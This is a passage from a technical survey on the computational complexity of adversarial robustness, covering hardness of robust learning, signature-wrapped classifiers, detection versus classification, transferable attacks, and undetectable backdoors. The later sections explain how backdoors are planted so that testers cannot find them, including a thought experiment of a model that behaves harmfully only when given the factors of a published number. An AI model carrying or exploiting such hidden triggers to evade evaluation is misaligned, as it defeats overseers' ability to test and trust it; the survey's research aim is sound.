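Photographs do not contain an error-correcting code or carry their label in the first bit. Degwekar and colleagues prove a converse that suggests natural tasks of this kind are unlikely: any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, in their sense, yields a one-way function. The proof applies the attacker's changes to examples with each label. Because a robust classifier can separate the two resulting collections, they must differ substantially, but no efficient algorithm can learn to tell them apart. Cryptographers already knew how to build a one-way function from such a pair. Under some further natural conditions, the task also yields a weak form of public-key encryption.

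They would find it very surprising if image recognition gave rise to public-key encryption. They therefore offer the optimistic interpretation that when a natural task has a robust classifier, there is also an efficient way to find one, though nobody has discovered it yet.

The converse is weaker than it may sound, because the theorem's definition of hardness is strict. One efficient attack must defeat all efficient learners and reduce each to guessing. A task might not meet this definition if learners could reach 70% robust accuracy but never 95%, or if each learned classifier was vulnerable to a different attack. The optimistic interpretation could still be true of photographs, but the theorem gives it only limited support.

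Gourdeau and colleagues get a similar separation from an even weaker assumption, that some class of rules is hard to learn in the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model. In this standard model, a learner must, with high probability, find a classifier with a low error rate from a reasonable number of examples. They take such a class, repeat each input bit 2k + 1 times and add the label at the end. For inputs of 100 bits and k = 10, the new inputs have 2,101 bits. An ordinary learner can read the label off the end, but a robust learner can't rely on that bit because an attacker may change any k bits. The original input can still be recovered, since k changes never overturn a majority among 2k + 1 copies.

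An efficient robust learner for the new task could be used to solve the original one. Someone with ordinary examples could convert them to the longer form and train the robust learner on them. To classify a new input whose label they didn't know, they would copy its bits and guess the last one. A wrong guess changes only one bit, so the robust classifier would usually still give the right answer. This argument works under both the corrupted-instance and the error-region definitions.

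### How much data robustness needs

Robust learning can also require too much data, though this depends heavily on how failure is defined. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, under the error-region definition, only trivial classes of rules on bit strings are robustly learnable from polynomially many examples for every data distribution. This holds even if the attacker can change only one bit and the learner has unlimited computing power.

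Some simple rules can't be learned robustly from a practical number of random examples, even when the inputs are uniformly random strings. Suppose the correct rule is one of two, each of which outputs "yes" only when its own set of 40 bits are all 1, and the two sets don't overlap. Each rule outputs "yes" on about one string in 10^12, so a million random examples will almost certainly all be labeled "no", and the learner can't tell which rule is correct. But for each rule, at least half of all strings have 20 or more ones among its 40 bits, so an attacker who may change 20 bits can usually make that rule output "yes" while the other outputs "no". Whatever classifier the learner chooses, its error-region risk averaged over the two rules is at least about 1/4. Gourdeau and colleagues show that for rules of this kind, the largest number of bits an attacker may change while still permitting robust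 learning from polynomially many random examples grows only like the logarithm of the input length.

This example is easy under the corrupted-instance definition because a classifier that always outputs "no" differs from the original label on only about one in 10^12 strings, and no attacker can change its output.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, use the corrupted-instance definition and reach a much more favourable conclusion. For a class of VC dimension d, they prove that a learner can get within η of the best robust risk in the class, with probability 1 − δ, from on the order of

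(d + ln(1/δ))/η²

examples, whatever changes the attacker may make. If some rule in the class has zero robust risk, η replaces η². Both formulas match ordinary PAC learning up to constant factors. Earlier bounds could be exponentially larger in d. (Independent work reached the zero-risk case slightly earlier.)

Their learner considers every subset of the training data. For each one, it finds a rule in the class with the fewest robust errors on that subset, and when some rule has zero robust risk, the final classifier takes a majority vote. The proof for this case leaves out each of the m examples in turn and counts the number q on which the vote then fails for some permitted change. It goes roughly as follows:

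1. At least 1/16 of all subsets give rules that err on q/5 or more of these q altered examples.
2. Once q exceeds d, rules from a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of errors on q inputs, where e ≈ 2.718. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from a sizeable share of subsets.
3. A rule makes no robust error on an example in its own subset. All the subsets behind that pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 examples, and only a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets do.
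4. It follows that 2^(q/5) is at most 16(eq/d)^d, which is impossible once q reaches 60d.

The average robust risk is therefore at most about 60d/m, or 1% for d = 10 and 60,000 examples.

The theorem doesn't contradict the constructions of Degwekar and colleagues, because it limits the number of examples, not the running time. A set of 100 examples has about 10^30 subsets, and each requires solving a robust training problem that may itself be hard. The theorem also compares worst cases, so robustness can still require more data than ordinary accuracy on particular distributions. Bubeck and colleagues' first paper cites a task with two Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, where one example is enough for ordinary accuracy but robustness requires at least on the order of √d examples.

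### An efficient learner for Gaussian data

In one setting, robustness has turned out to add little to the running time either. Lange and colleagues assume that inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, but make no assumption about the labels. They compare their learner with the most accurate classifier whose boundary volume is at most Kr at every radius r. If that classifier has error rate opt, theirs has an error rate of at most opt + η and a boundary volume of at most a constant times Kr. The running time is

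d^Õ(K²/η² + K⁴r²/η⁴),

where Õ hides constant and logarithmic factors. When Kr is at most about η, the first term dominates, and the exponent is about K²/η².

Earlier methods fitted a polynomial to the labels and returned one label where it was above a threshold and the other label elsewhere. This gave good accuracy, but the result could have a large boundary volume even at a small radius. An obvious remedy is to require that the polynomial P vary little within the ball around a typical input:

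the average of [ max P(x + z) − min P(x + z) over ‖z‖ ≤ r ] is at most a constant times Kr.

The trouble is that finding the maximum of a polynomial over a ball is NP-hard in general.

Lange and colleagues avoid this maximisation by adding one coordinate, a, and looking for a polynomial Q(x, a). They want Q(x, 0) to fit the labels, Q(x, r) to be an upper bound on its values within distance r of x, and Q(x, −r) to be a lower bound. The following condition is enough:

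‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

The left side is the fastest rate at which Q can change as x moves, and the right side is the rate at which Q rises with a. Along the straight line from (x + z, 0) to (x, r), where z has length at most r, the move in x can lower Q by at most its length times ‖∇ₓQ‖, while the increase in a raises Q by at least as much. So Q(x, r) is at least Q(x + z, 0) for every permitted z, and a similar argument gives the lower bound. These bounds may be loose, but computing them requires only two evaluations of Q.

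The condition is also convex in the coefficients of Q, so an efficient algorithm can search for a suitable polynomial. The real algorithm enforces the condition only approximately, on average over random points, and then smooths Q to make the bounds reliable. Finally, it picks a random threshold between 0 and 1. The label can change within the ball around x only if the threshold falls between the lower and upper bounds, so a small average gap between the bounds means a small expected boundary volume.

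"Efficient" here means polynomial in d for fixed K and η. With K = 1, η = 0.1 and the 3,072 values of a small image, an exponent of 100 would give more than 10^348 steps, even without the hidden factors. Lower bounds for statistical-query learners have nearly the same exponent when accuracy is the only goal, so robustness isn't the main reason for this running time. The Gaussian assumption also matters, because encoded strings like those of Degwekar and colleagues are nothing like Gaussian data.

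### Whom the hardness hinders

| Result | What is hard | Who is hindered |
|---|---|---|
| NP-completeness of attack and verification (Katz and colleagues, Marro and Lombardi) | Finding a failing input, or proving that there is none, for every ReLU network | The attacker and the defender, on the hardest networks |
| Second-level hardness of robust training (Marro and Lombardi) | Choosing robust weights from a restricted set | The defender |
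| Counter-Attack (Marro and Lombardi) | Checking each input; attacking beyond the checked radius | The defender, and to a greater degree the attacker, both in the worst case |
| Constructed learning tasks (Degwekar and colleagues, Gourdeau and colleagues) | Finding a robust classifier from examples | The defender; changing one bit is enough for the attack |
| Learning from Gaussian data (Lange and colleagues) | Learning an accurate classifier, robust or not | The defender, with little extra cost for robustness |

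Only the learning tasks in the fourth row involve cryptographic hardness, and that hardness hinders the defender. The hardness results for attackers are all worst-case, so none of these theorems establishes the infeasibility claim for a classifier that someone might use. Establishing it would require a classifier that its designer can build efficiently but whose failing inputs are hard to find on average.

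## Classifiers proved robust only against bounded attackers

Garg and colleagues constructed such a classifier by attaching digital signatures to its inputs. Most inputs have another input nearby on which the classifier fails. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find it, but an efficient attacker would have to forge a signature to do so. The construction starts from any classification task and any classifier h for it, however fragile, and modifies both.

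Suppose h classifies the 24,576-bit images from the introduction. It is wrong on 2% of them, and it can be made wrong on 90% of them by flipping at most 40 bits in each.

### Signing every input

One labelled example of the new task comes from the following procedure:

1. Draw an image x and its label y from the original distribution.
2. Generate a fresh pair of keys, a secret one for signing and a public one for checking signatures. Let the public key have 256 bits.
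3. Sign x with the secret key, which gives a signature σ of, say, 512 bits.
4. Encode the public key with an error-correcting code. Let the encoded key K have 20,000 bits, from which a decoder recovers the key after any 2,000 flips.
5. Output (x, σ, K) as the new input, with the old label y. The secret key is not part of it.

The new classifier h′ decodes the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid for x, h′ returns h(x). Otherwise it returns ⋆, the symbol for tampering. An input now has 45,088 bits, and the attacker may flip any 2,000 of them.

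The table shows why both the signature and the code are there.

| Version | Attack | Bits to flip | Requires a forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | Alter the image | at most 40 | no |
| Signature, but key not encoded | Alter the image, insert one's own key, sign | at most 40 + 256 + 512 = 808 | no |
| Full construction, original key | Alter the image, replace the signature | at most 40 + 512 = 552 | yes |
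| Full construction, new key | Alter the image, insert one's own encoded key, sign | more than 2,000 | no |

Generating fresh keys for every input avoids two problems with using one key pair for the whole task, a simpler design that Garg and colleagues consider first. With a single pair, the learner would need the public key to build h′, but in the standard model of learning it receives only examples. If it could be given extra information, it could simply be given a robust classifier. Also, only the holder of the secret key could produce new examples, but the security game lets the attacker draw as many as it likes.

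The signature has to be short so that an unbounded attacker can replace it within 2,000 flips. A 5,000-bit signature could be just as hard to forge, but a failing input within that limit would no longer be guaranteed, so the gap between bounded and unbounded attackers would be unproven. Garg and colleagues use signatures whose length grows only as a power of the logarithm of the key length. These signatures require assuming that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, which is a stronger assumption than that one-way functions exist.

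### The theorem and its proof

Write n for the length of the encoded key, e for the share of flipped bits that the code can correct (0.1 in the example), ℓ(n) for the length of the signature and α for the error rate of h. Theorem 8 has two parts. For every polynomial s(n),

C(h′, en, s(n)) ≤ α + negl(n),

and for every budget b,

R(h′, b + ℓ(n)) ≥ R(h, b).

In the example, a bounded attacker allowed 2,000 flips wins at most about 2% of games, even though at least 90% of inputs are within 552 flips of an input on which the classifier fails.

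The second part is easy to prove because an unbounded attacker can find the 40 bits that fool h, flip them, and try all 2^512 possible signatures until one is valid for the altered image.

For the first part, suppose that a bounded attacker wins by submitting (x′, σ′, K′). There are two cases:

- The image is unchanged. Then h′ can only return h(x) or ⋆, so the attacker has won only because h was already wrong on x. This happens with probability α. Finding a second valid signature for the same image achieves nothing.
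- The image is different. The attacker has flipped at most 2,000 bits, so K′ still decodes to the original key. Since h′ did not return ⋆, σ′ is a valid signature on x′ under that key, and the attacker has signed a new message without the secret key.

An attacker who often wins in the second way could be used to build a forger. The forger receives a public key, draws an image, requests the one signature the signature game allows, and combines all three into an input. It then runs the attacker on that input and submits the resulting image and signature. The forger succeeds as often as the attacker wins with a changed image and takes only slightly longer to run, so this is close to the ideal reduction Barthe describes. If attackers of a given size can forge signatures with probability at most 2^−100, then slightly smaller attackers beat h′ with probability at most 0.02 + 2^−100. The guarantee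 also covers white-box attackers, because the classifier contains no secrets.

h′ detects edits to a picture but doesn't recognise the edited picture. It returns ⋆ if even one bit of the image changes, including by accident in transmission, and the game doesn't count this as a failure. The original task also stays fixed as n grows, so the key takes up a growing share of the input. At n = 300,000, the budget of 30,000 flips exceeds the length of the image, so the attacker could replace the whole picture but would still have to forge a signature.

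Theorem 8 concerns one classifier, and the same task may have another with no failing inputs. For photographs one presumably exists, since small changes don't fool people. Garg and colleagues therefore also apply their construction to tasks that are hard to learn robustly, like those of Degwekar and colleagues. Every polynomial-time learner for the resulting task then produces a classifier that unbounded attackers nearly always defeat. Yet the task has a classifier that withstands bounded attackers even when their budget is proportional to n. ("Nearly always" requires a task with many labels. If there are only two, a classifier that always returns the more common one is right at least half the time, whatever the attacker does.)

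### A classifier that must give a label

A classifier that has to output a label can't return ⋆. For this case Garg and colleagues designed a task in which the labels 0 and 1 are equally likely and each input has three parts:

- a string x, encoded with the error-correcting code
- a public key, encoded in the same way
- n copies of a short string, which is a valid signature on x if the label is 1 and an invalid one if the label is 0

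The classifier returns 1 if at least one of the n copies is valid, and 0 otherwise. Without an attacker, it is always right.

To turn a 1 into a 0, an attacker has to spoil every copy, which takes at least n flips, more than the budget of en. x needs encoding here because changing it would otherwise spoil all the copies at once. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker needs just one valid signature. A bounded attacker can produce one only with negligible probability. An unbounded attacker finds one by exhaustive search and writes it over one of the copies, using at most ℓ(n) flips. Computational risk is therefore negligible, while robust risk is 1/2, no better than random guessing. With n = 20,000 and 512-bit signatures, an input has 10.28 million bits, and the unbounded attacker changes at most 0.005% of them.

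The failing inputs come from the classifier's rule, however, and a better rule gets rid of them. Suppose the classifier returns 1 only if more than half of the copies are valid. Each flip can change the validity of at most one copy, so an attacker with 2,000 flips can affect at most 2,000 of the 20,000 copies, and the majority stays as it was. This holds even for unbounded attackers. The construction does prove that bounded and unbounded attackers can differ enormously in what they achieve against a given classifier, but its task can be solved robustly without any cryptographic assumption. The task also doesn't involve recognising anything, since the label only records whether a signature is valid. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this construction, unlike their first, can't start from an arbitrary task.

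### Any gap implies hard problems

Both constructions rest on unproven assumptions, and Garg and colleagues show that some such assumption is unavoidable. Their Theorem 18 applies to any efficient learner whose robust risk exceeds its computational risk by at least one over a polynomial in n, if efficient algorithms can also sample from the data distribution and measure distances. Such a learner can be used to efficiently generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but efficient algorithms find one with only negligible probability. NP search problems would then be hard on average as well as in the worst case.

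The proof turns attacks into formulas:

1. Play the challenger's part in the security game, by training a classifier h and drawing a labelled input (x, y).
2. Write the condition "x′ is within b flips of x and h(x′) ≠ y" as a logical formula. A standard translation does this for any condition that an efficient algorithm can check. The solutions of the formula are the failing inputs near x.
3. Bundle many such formulas together, and ask for solutions to a certain share of them.

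Bundling is necessary because a single formula is not reliable enough. With a robust risk of 0.9 and a computational risk of 0.02, a formula has a solution 90% of the time, and an efficient algorithm finds one at most 2% of the time. If a bundle of 100 formulas requires solutions to at least 46, the chance that fewer than 46 have solutions is below 1 in 10^16, by Hoeffding's inequality.

Suppose an efficient algorithm solves a share p of these bundles. Someone with a new formula could put it at a random position among 99 others that they generated themselves. Whenever the algorithm solves the bundle, there is at least a 46% chance that it solved the new formula. It would therefore solve new formulas with probability at least 0.46p. This can't exceed 0.02, so p is at most about 4%. Requiring solutions to many bundles at once then makes the chance of success negligible.

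An unconditional proof that some learner has such a gap would therefore also prove that some NP search problems have no efficient algorithm, and whether any such problems exist is a major open question in computer science. So any proof that attacks on an image classifier are infeasible, in this asymptotic sense, will have to start from an assumption.

The converse is weaker than Naor and Yogev's result for Bloom filters, which recovers one-way functions. Building a one-way function requires generating hard problems together with their solutions, and the procedure above generates only the problems. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a gap between computational and robust risk always yields a one-way function.

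### What detection adds

The first construction depends on being able to return ⋆. Against unbounded attackers, this option is worth only a factor of two in distance, as Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves. Suppose that a detector labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects. One can then build a classifier that never rejects and is right everywhere within ε/2 of x. Given an altered input, it does the following:

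1. If the detector accepts the altered input, return the detector's label.
2. Otherwise, search for any input within ε/2 of the altered one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that.

The search always finds something, because x itself is close enough. Whatever it finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, where the detector never gives a wrong label. Coding theorists use the same argument to show that a code that detects k errors can correct k/2.

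The reverse also holds. A classifier that is right within ε/2 of x can be turned into a detector that is robust within ε by rejecting every input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack carries out this kind of check. If an altered input within ε of x passes the check, the midpoint between it and x must have the same label as the altered input. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so that label is correct.

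Both conversions are impractical because they need a search that may take exponential time, but Tramèr uses the first to test whether published claims are plausible. He found that the claims for 12 of 14 detectors implied classifiers far more robust than the best known. One detector for small photographs supposedly achieved 75% robust accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best existing one managed 30%. The designers of most of these detectors had tested them only against fixed attacks. Tramèr doubts that the implied classifiers could be so much more robust just because they are extremely slow, since a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers, and the conversion requires no extra data.

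He also notes that the conversion doesn't carry over to results based on computational hardness. In the signature example, suppose an attacker flips a single bit of the image, so that h′ returns ⋆. The converted classifier then searches for an accepted input within 1,000 flips. The original is one flip away, but an image that fools h and has a valid signature is at most 553 flips away. If the exhaustive search finds that image first, the converted classifier gives the wrong label, because the search has found a forgery that the attacker couldn't compute. Detection can therefore protect against bounded attackers without yielding the same protection for a classifier that always answers.

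### Defences, transferable attacks and watermarks

One can also ask, for a given task, whether bounded defenders or bounded attackers have the upper hand. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, began a theoretical study of detecting attacks compared with mitigating them, that is, answering correctly in spite of them. In a later version with a third co-author, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, drop the perturbation budget and let the attacker submit anything. They limit everybody's circuit size instead, and define two possible outcomes:

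- An adversarial defence is a classifier, fixed in advance, with a rule for flagging inputs. Whatever the attacker does, either the classifier labels its inputs correctly or the rule flags them more often than ordinary inputs.
- A transferable attack is a way of producing inputs that every defender in some class often gets wrong and none can tell apart from ordinary ones.

They prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of these if the stronger side has quadratically more resources. Ignoring constant factors, either an attack of size S works on all defenders of size √S, or a defence of size S works against all attackers of size √S. If S is 10^12 gates, the weaker side has a million.

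The proof uses a game between small attackers and small defenders. A defender's score is its chance of labelling the attacker's input correctly, plus its advantage in telling such inputs from ordinary ones. In such a game, each side has a nearly optimal strategy that picks at random from a few circuits, and a circuit of size S can contain them all. If the defenders' best score is low, the attackers' mixture is a transferable attack. If it is high, the defenders' mixture becomes the flagging rule for an ordinary learned classifier. For each input, a secret coin toss determines which of two tests the rule applies: whether the mixture flags the input, or whether the mixture and the classifier disagree about its label.

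This last check relies on every input having only one correct label, so that a disagreement reveals an error. The argument fails when a model generates text, because two different answers may both be acceptable. Gluch and colleagues constructed a generative task that has neither a defence nor a transferable attack when the gap in resources is less than quadratic. Each question in this task gives a point in a long step-by-step calculation, and a correct answer must continue from there. An attacker can feed a model its own answers until they go beyond anything the model's training could have computed, and can use encryption to hide from the model how far along a question is. This defeats any model fixed in advance, but a defender who carries out about √S more steps after receiving the question can still answer it, so mitigation is possible even though no fixed defence exists. The result relies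 on several advanced cryptographic assumptions, and it is not known whether any classification task behaves the same way below the quadratic gap.

Gluch, Turan, Nagarajan and Pokutta (2024) had earlier proved a version with a third possibility, a watermark, which here means a hidden behaviour that a model's owner plants to recognise the model later. As Gluch and colleagues recount, the earlier paper showed that a task has a watermark, a defence or a transferable attack, and that transferable attacks can't in general be removed from the list. The new proof shows that the watermark is unnecessary when the gap in resources is quadratic. Neither version determines which possibility holds for photographs.

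### Security from signatures, not from learning

The security of Garg and colleagues' first construction comes entirely from the signatures. The proof uses no property of h except its error rate, so it applies equally to a network trained for robustness and to the linear classifier from the introduction. As with Almashaqbeh and colleagues' learned Bloom filters, the classifier inside the system is as easy to fool as it would be on its own.

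The guarantee also depends on the attacker being unable to change much of the key. An attacker who writes the whole input, as malware writers do, can choose an image that fools h, generate a new key pair, sign the image, and submit the image, signature and public key together. h′ will accept them because the signature shows only that the image matches the key submitted with it. A single secret key sealed inside a camera would be more useful, since a valid signature would then show that the picture came from that camera and that nobody had edited it. But the camera would still sign a picture of a stop sign that someone had put stickers on.

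Garg and colleagues expect readers to call their task ad hoc, and they give several replies. The first is that nobody had proved that computational hardness could help robustness. This is a good answer to anyone who thought it never could. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had shown that hardness doesn't help for product distributions, but the example with signed inputs shows that this result doesn't extend to every task.

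They also argue that more natural tasks could have a similar gap because a long input can be altered in so many ways, but that number doesn't protect the linear classifier. Third, they argue that existing certificates guard against unbounded attackers, so certificates against bounded ones might give better guarantees for defences people already use. That is possible, but such a certificate would need a computationally hard problem somewhere in the trained network, and the signature construction doesn't help us find one.

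Wrapping a task in cryptography can also make it vulnerable. Gluch and colleagues take any task with two labels, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs, and add a public encryption key and an encrypted bit to each input. The correct label is the original one if the bit is 0 and the opposite one if it is 1. In ordinary data the bit is always 0, so a learner can ignore it and do as well as before. An attacker encrypts a random bit instead. No efficient defender can tell which bit it is without the secret key, so any such defender is wrong about half the time and cannot detect the attack. If one wrapper can make any classifier secure against bounded attackers and another can make any two-label task insecure, we learn little from either about the task inside.

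Tramèr argues that some efficient process can recognize images despite small changes, because people do, so hiding the failing inputs may not be necessary. Whether they can be hidden remains open. Garg and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether natural problems such as image classification can have classifiers that are robust only against bounded attackers. When Gluch and colleagues reviewed the computational work on adversarial examples in October 2026, they cited the signature construction for this kind of robustness and mentioned no counterpart for natural, unsigned data.

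## Backdoors that only a key holder can use

Garg and colleagues use signatures to defend against attackers, but whoever trains a classifier can also use them to plant a backdoor, a hidden change that lets the holder of a secret key make the classifier fail at will. For everyone else, producing a failing input can be as hard as forging a signature. The claim that failing inputs are infeasible to find can therefore be true of a classifier even though the key holder can defeat it on any input.

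*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But the company may have built it so that slightly changing the last digits of the requested amount guarantees approval, and may sell the right digits to applicants.

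A backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms. The first trains a classifier h̃ and also outputs a key. The second takes an input x and the key, and returns a nearby x′ with h̃(x′) ≠ h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable relative to an honest training algorithm if no polynomial-time test can distinguish h̃ from that algorithm's output with more than negligible advantage. A black-box test may only query the classifier, while a white-box test also sees its weights. Both kinds of test can measure accuracy, so an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably reduce it.

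### A signature check as a trigger

The first construction works for any classifier h. Take the 24,576-bit images from the introduction and a scheme with 512-bit signatures. The trainer generates a pair of keys, builds the public one into the classifier, and reserves the lowest bit of 513 of the 3,072 colour values. One reserved bit, y, names a label, and the other 512 hold a string σ. The new classifier follows two rules:

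- If σ is a valid signature on the rest of the image together with y, return the label y.
- Otherwise, return h(x).

To get a particular label, the key holder sets y, signs, and writes the signature into the image. This changes at most 513 colour values, each by one brightness level out of 256, so every image has a failing input that looks identical to it.

Without the secret key, even someone who has the weights can't efficiently find a single input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, because that would require forging a signature. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable for every training procedure, assuming only that one-way functions exist. Seeing triggered images also doesn't help an observer make new ones, a property that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call non-replicability.

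The classifier's signature check can fit into a network four layers deep, so it needn't make a deep network any deeper, but there is no proof that someone who inspects the weights would miss it.

The bank might hope to destroy the backdoor by training the classifier further on its own data. Ordinary data never set off the check, so in most natural versions the gradient for the weights inside it is zero and they stay as they are. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that any network of hard threshold units can be made immune to gradient descent. The trainer puts three copies side by side and takes a majority vote. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy and leaves the output alone, so every gradient is zero. (A bank that found that further training changed nothing at all would have good reason to be suspicious.)

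### Backdoors that survive a look at the weights

The second construction withstands white-box tests, but only for particular training methods. The main one is random Fourier features, which produces classifiers of the form

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. The method draws the weights gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution and the shifts bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. It never adjusts either and trains only the wᵢ.

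A dishonest trainer first picks a secret vector s. They then draw each gᵢ from a distribution that looks Gaussian but makes ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ almost exactly a whole number k plus one half. Adding s to an input moves each cosine's angle by 2π(k + ½), which is an odd number of half-turns, and

cos(θ + (2k + 1)π) = −cos θ.

Every term changes sign, so the sum does too, and the label flips unless the sum was extremely close to zero.

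The trainer can do everything else honestly, including training on exactly the data the client supplied. A client who wants proof that the algorithm ran correctly would also need proof that its random numbers were random. Distinguishing the doctored vectors from Gaussian ones is at least as hard as certain lattice problems from the same family as those behind ML-KEM. A similar backdoor works for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs, under a different hardness assumption.

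The Fourier backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the secret s. Its security guarantee is also asymptotic. For inputs with d values, s has about d^(1/c) non-zero entries, where the trainer chooses the constant c. A small image has 3,072 values, so with c = 2, s has about 55 non-zero entries. The security then depends on a lattice problem in 55 dimensions, which existing algorithms solve easily. By comparison, ML-KEM uses at least 512 dimensions. For s to have 512 non-zero entries at c = 2, the inputs would need about 262,000 values.

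Neither white-box construction covers networks in which training adjusts every layer, as it does in most networks people use. Several recent papers try to get closer to that case. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) plants backdoors in two standard image architectures, ResNet18 and a vision transformer. SmoothInv, a tool that reconstructs a likely trigger for each class, didn't reliably identify the class the backdoor led to, because the triggers it reconstructed also worked well for other classes. The failure of one detector is much weaker evidence than a proof that covers all efficient detectors. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) aims for such a proof, but compares the backdoored classifier with a reference distribution of clean ones that need not match the output of any real training algorithm. An auditor who knew what honest training usually produces might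 therefore notice a difference.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) considers detectors with unlimited computing power. The trainer picks a vector z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and draws the first layer's weights so that each row's product with z is smaller than κ√n, for a small constant κ, instead of the usual size of about √n. Moving an input a long way along z then changes the first layer's output unusually little, so the key holder can make inputs that are far apart but that the network barely distinguishes. Random weights drawn without a backdoor also have such vectors. With 200 rows, n = 1,000 and κ = 0.1, there are about 2^270 of them on average, but the probability that a randomly chosen vector is one of them is only about 2^−730. The trainer knows one by design, which needn't leave any visible trace in the weights.

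Most backdoors in the experimental literature are created by data poisoning, which means planting misleading examples in the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that these backdoors lack cryptographic protection. If ordinary training can learn the backdoor's triggering rule from examples, then that rule is efficiently learnable and can't belong to a class that is hard to learn. This argument doesn't apply to a signature check, because the trainer writes it in directly.

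### Robust classifiers with a failing input near every point

Even if a training algorithm always produced classifiers with no failing inputs, a trainer could add the signature backdoor to one of them. Every input to the backdoored classifier would then have a failing input nearby, but without the key no efficient algorithm could find one, or use queries to tell the backdoored classifier from the original. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that undetectable backdoors are a significant obstacle to certifying that a given classifier is robust.

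The obstacle is greatest for someone who can only query the classifier, since the signature backdoor works with every training algorithm. For someone who has the weights, the obstacle depends on the algorithm. An efficient method that could certify most of an algorithm's honestly trained classifiers would also be a white-box test for backdoors within the certified distance, because it could never certify a classifier that has one. So if an algorithm allows such a backdoor to be undetectable even with the weights, no efficient method can certify most of its honest classifiers. Certificates and smoothing are useful because they don't depend on finding the trigger.

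In Garg and colleagues' security game, adding the signature backdoor raises the robust risk to 1 but the computational risk by only a negligible amount, even though the key holder would win every round. A claim that failing inputs are infeasible to find therefore has to specify for whom. A bank would want to know whether the claim covers the company that trained the classifier, its former employees, and anyone who might steal the key. The definition doesn't settle this for a finished classifier, because the maximum is then taken over all small circuits, including one with the key built in.

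### A trigger that nobody holds

A thought experiment from writing on AI alignment describes a backdoor whose key nobody holds. In it, a large number N is published, and nobody knows the two primes whose product is N. A model behaves well unless its input contains two numbers greater than 1 whose product is N, in which case it does something harmful. The model can check for this with a single multiplication, but a tester would have to factor N to see the harmful behaviour.

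This can work without anyone holding a secret, and the factors of N need not be stored in the model. The trigger could arrive years later, when a better algorithm or a quantum computer factors N and the result appears in the news. A trigger that a tester can't feasibly find today may be easy to produce by then. The definitions in the security game don't capture this because they bound the attacker's resources without accounting for information discovered later. A limit on perturbation size doesn't protect against it either, since the input need not be close to an ordinary one.

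A tester who has the weights may be able to find the multiplication and recognise its purpose. They could then force the check to return "yes" and see what happens, without knowing the factors. The thought experiment is most worrying when the check can't be recognised in the weights.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, separates two reasons why testing can miss a trigger. The first is that triggers may be rare. If one test input in a million sets off the bad behaviour, 100,000 random tests miss it about 90% of the time, and detecting it with 95% probability takes about three million tests. Choosing queries cleverly doesn't help if a suitable random function determines which inputs are triggers. But on average such triggers are just as rare in use as in testing. The second reason applies to triggers that are common in deployment but that testers practically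 never meet. Here the paper uses trapdoor functions, which are easy to invert only with a secret. The paper states that someone with the secret can set off unsafe behaviour at will, while no efficient tester without it can distinguish the model from a safe one with more than negligible advantage. The published number N plays the same role in the thought experiment, except that nobody may have the secret yet.

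The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists a related problem in its research agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*. The problem, which the agenda credits to Irving and colleagues (2025), is "eliciting bad contexts", or using an AI system itself to construct the situations in which it would behave maliciously. A solution could help developers create training data that resemble deployment closely enough for good behaviour to carry over. No efficient method can work for every system. The model with the published number is a counterexample, because it contains N and the check but not the factors. AISI asks whether the problem becomes solvable for systems in which a small circuit calls on larger components that researchers understand only roughly. Since most encryption needs large circuits, the known results on the hardness of detecting backdoors might not apply to these systems.

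Under cryptographic assumptions, some models have harmful inputs that no efficient external filter can reliably recognise, so putting a separate filter in front of a model doesn't always avoid the difficulty.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove backdoors without detecting them. It compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without any need to see them, an analogy it credits to Or Zamir. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. If a program adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on 15% of inputs, a user who wants to add x and y can pick a random u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and have it add the two answers. Each of the first two requests is random whatever x and y are, so someone who has corrupted the answer for one particular pair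 gains nothing. Repeating this and taking the most common result makes errors very rare.

Their simplest result applies this to models that predict a number. Suppose inputs are uniform over a bounded convex region in n dimensions, and the correct answer is a linear function h of the input, possibly with an added constant. An untrusted model gives h's value to within δ/(20n) on 99% of inputs and may give anything at all on the other 1%. A user wants the answer at x*, which the attacker may have chosen. The method works as follows:

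1. Draw a random input x, and let R be the distance from x* to the edge of the region in the direction of x.
2. Pick a second point x′ in the same direction, at distance R·u^(1/n) from x*, where u is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Query the model at x and x′, and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x*.
4. Repeat, and take the median of the results.

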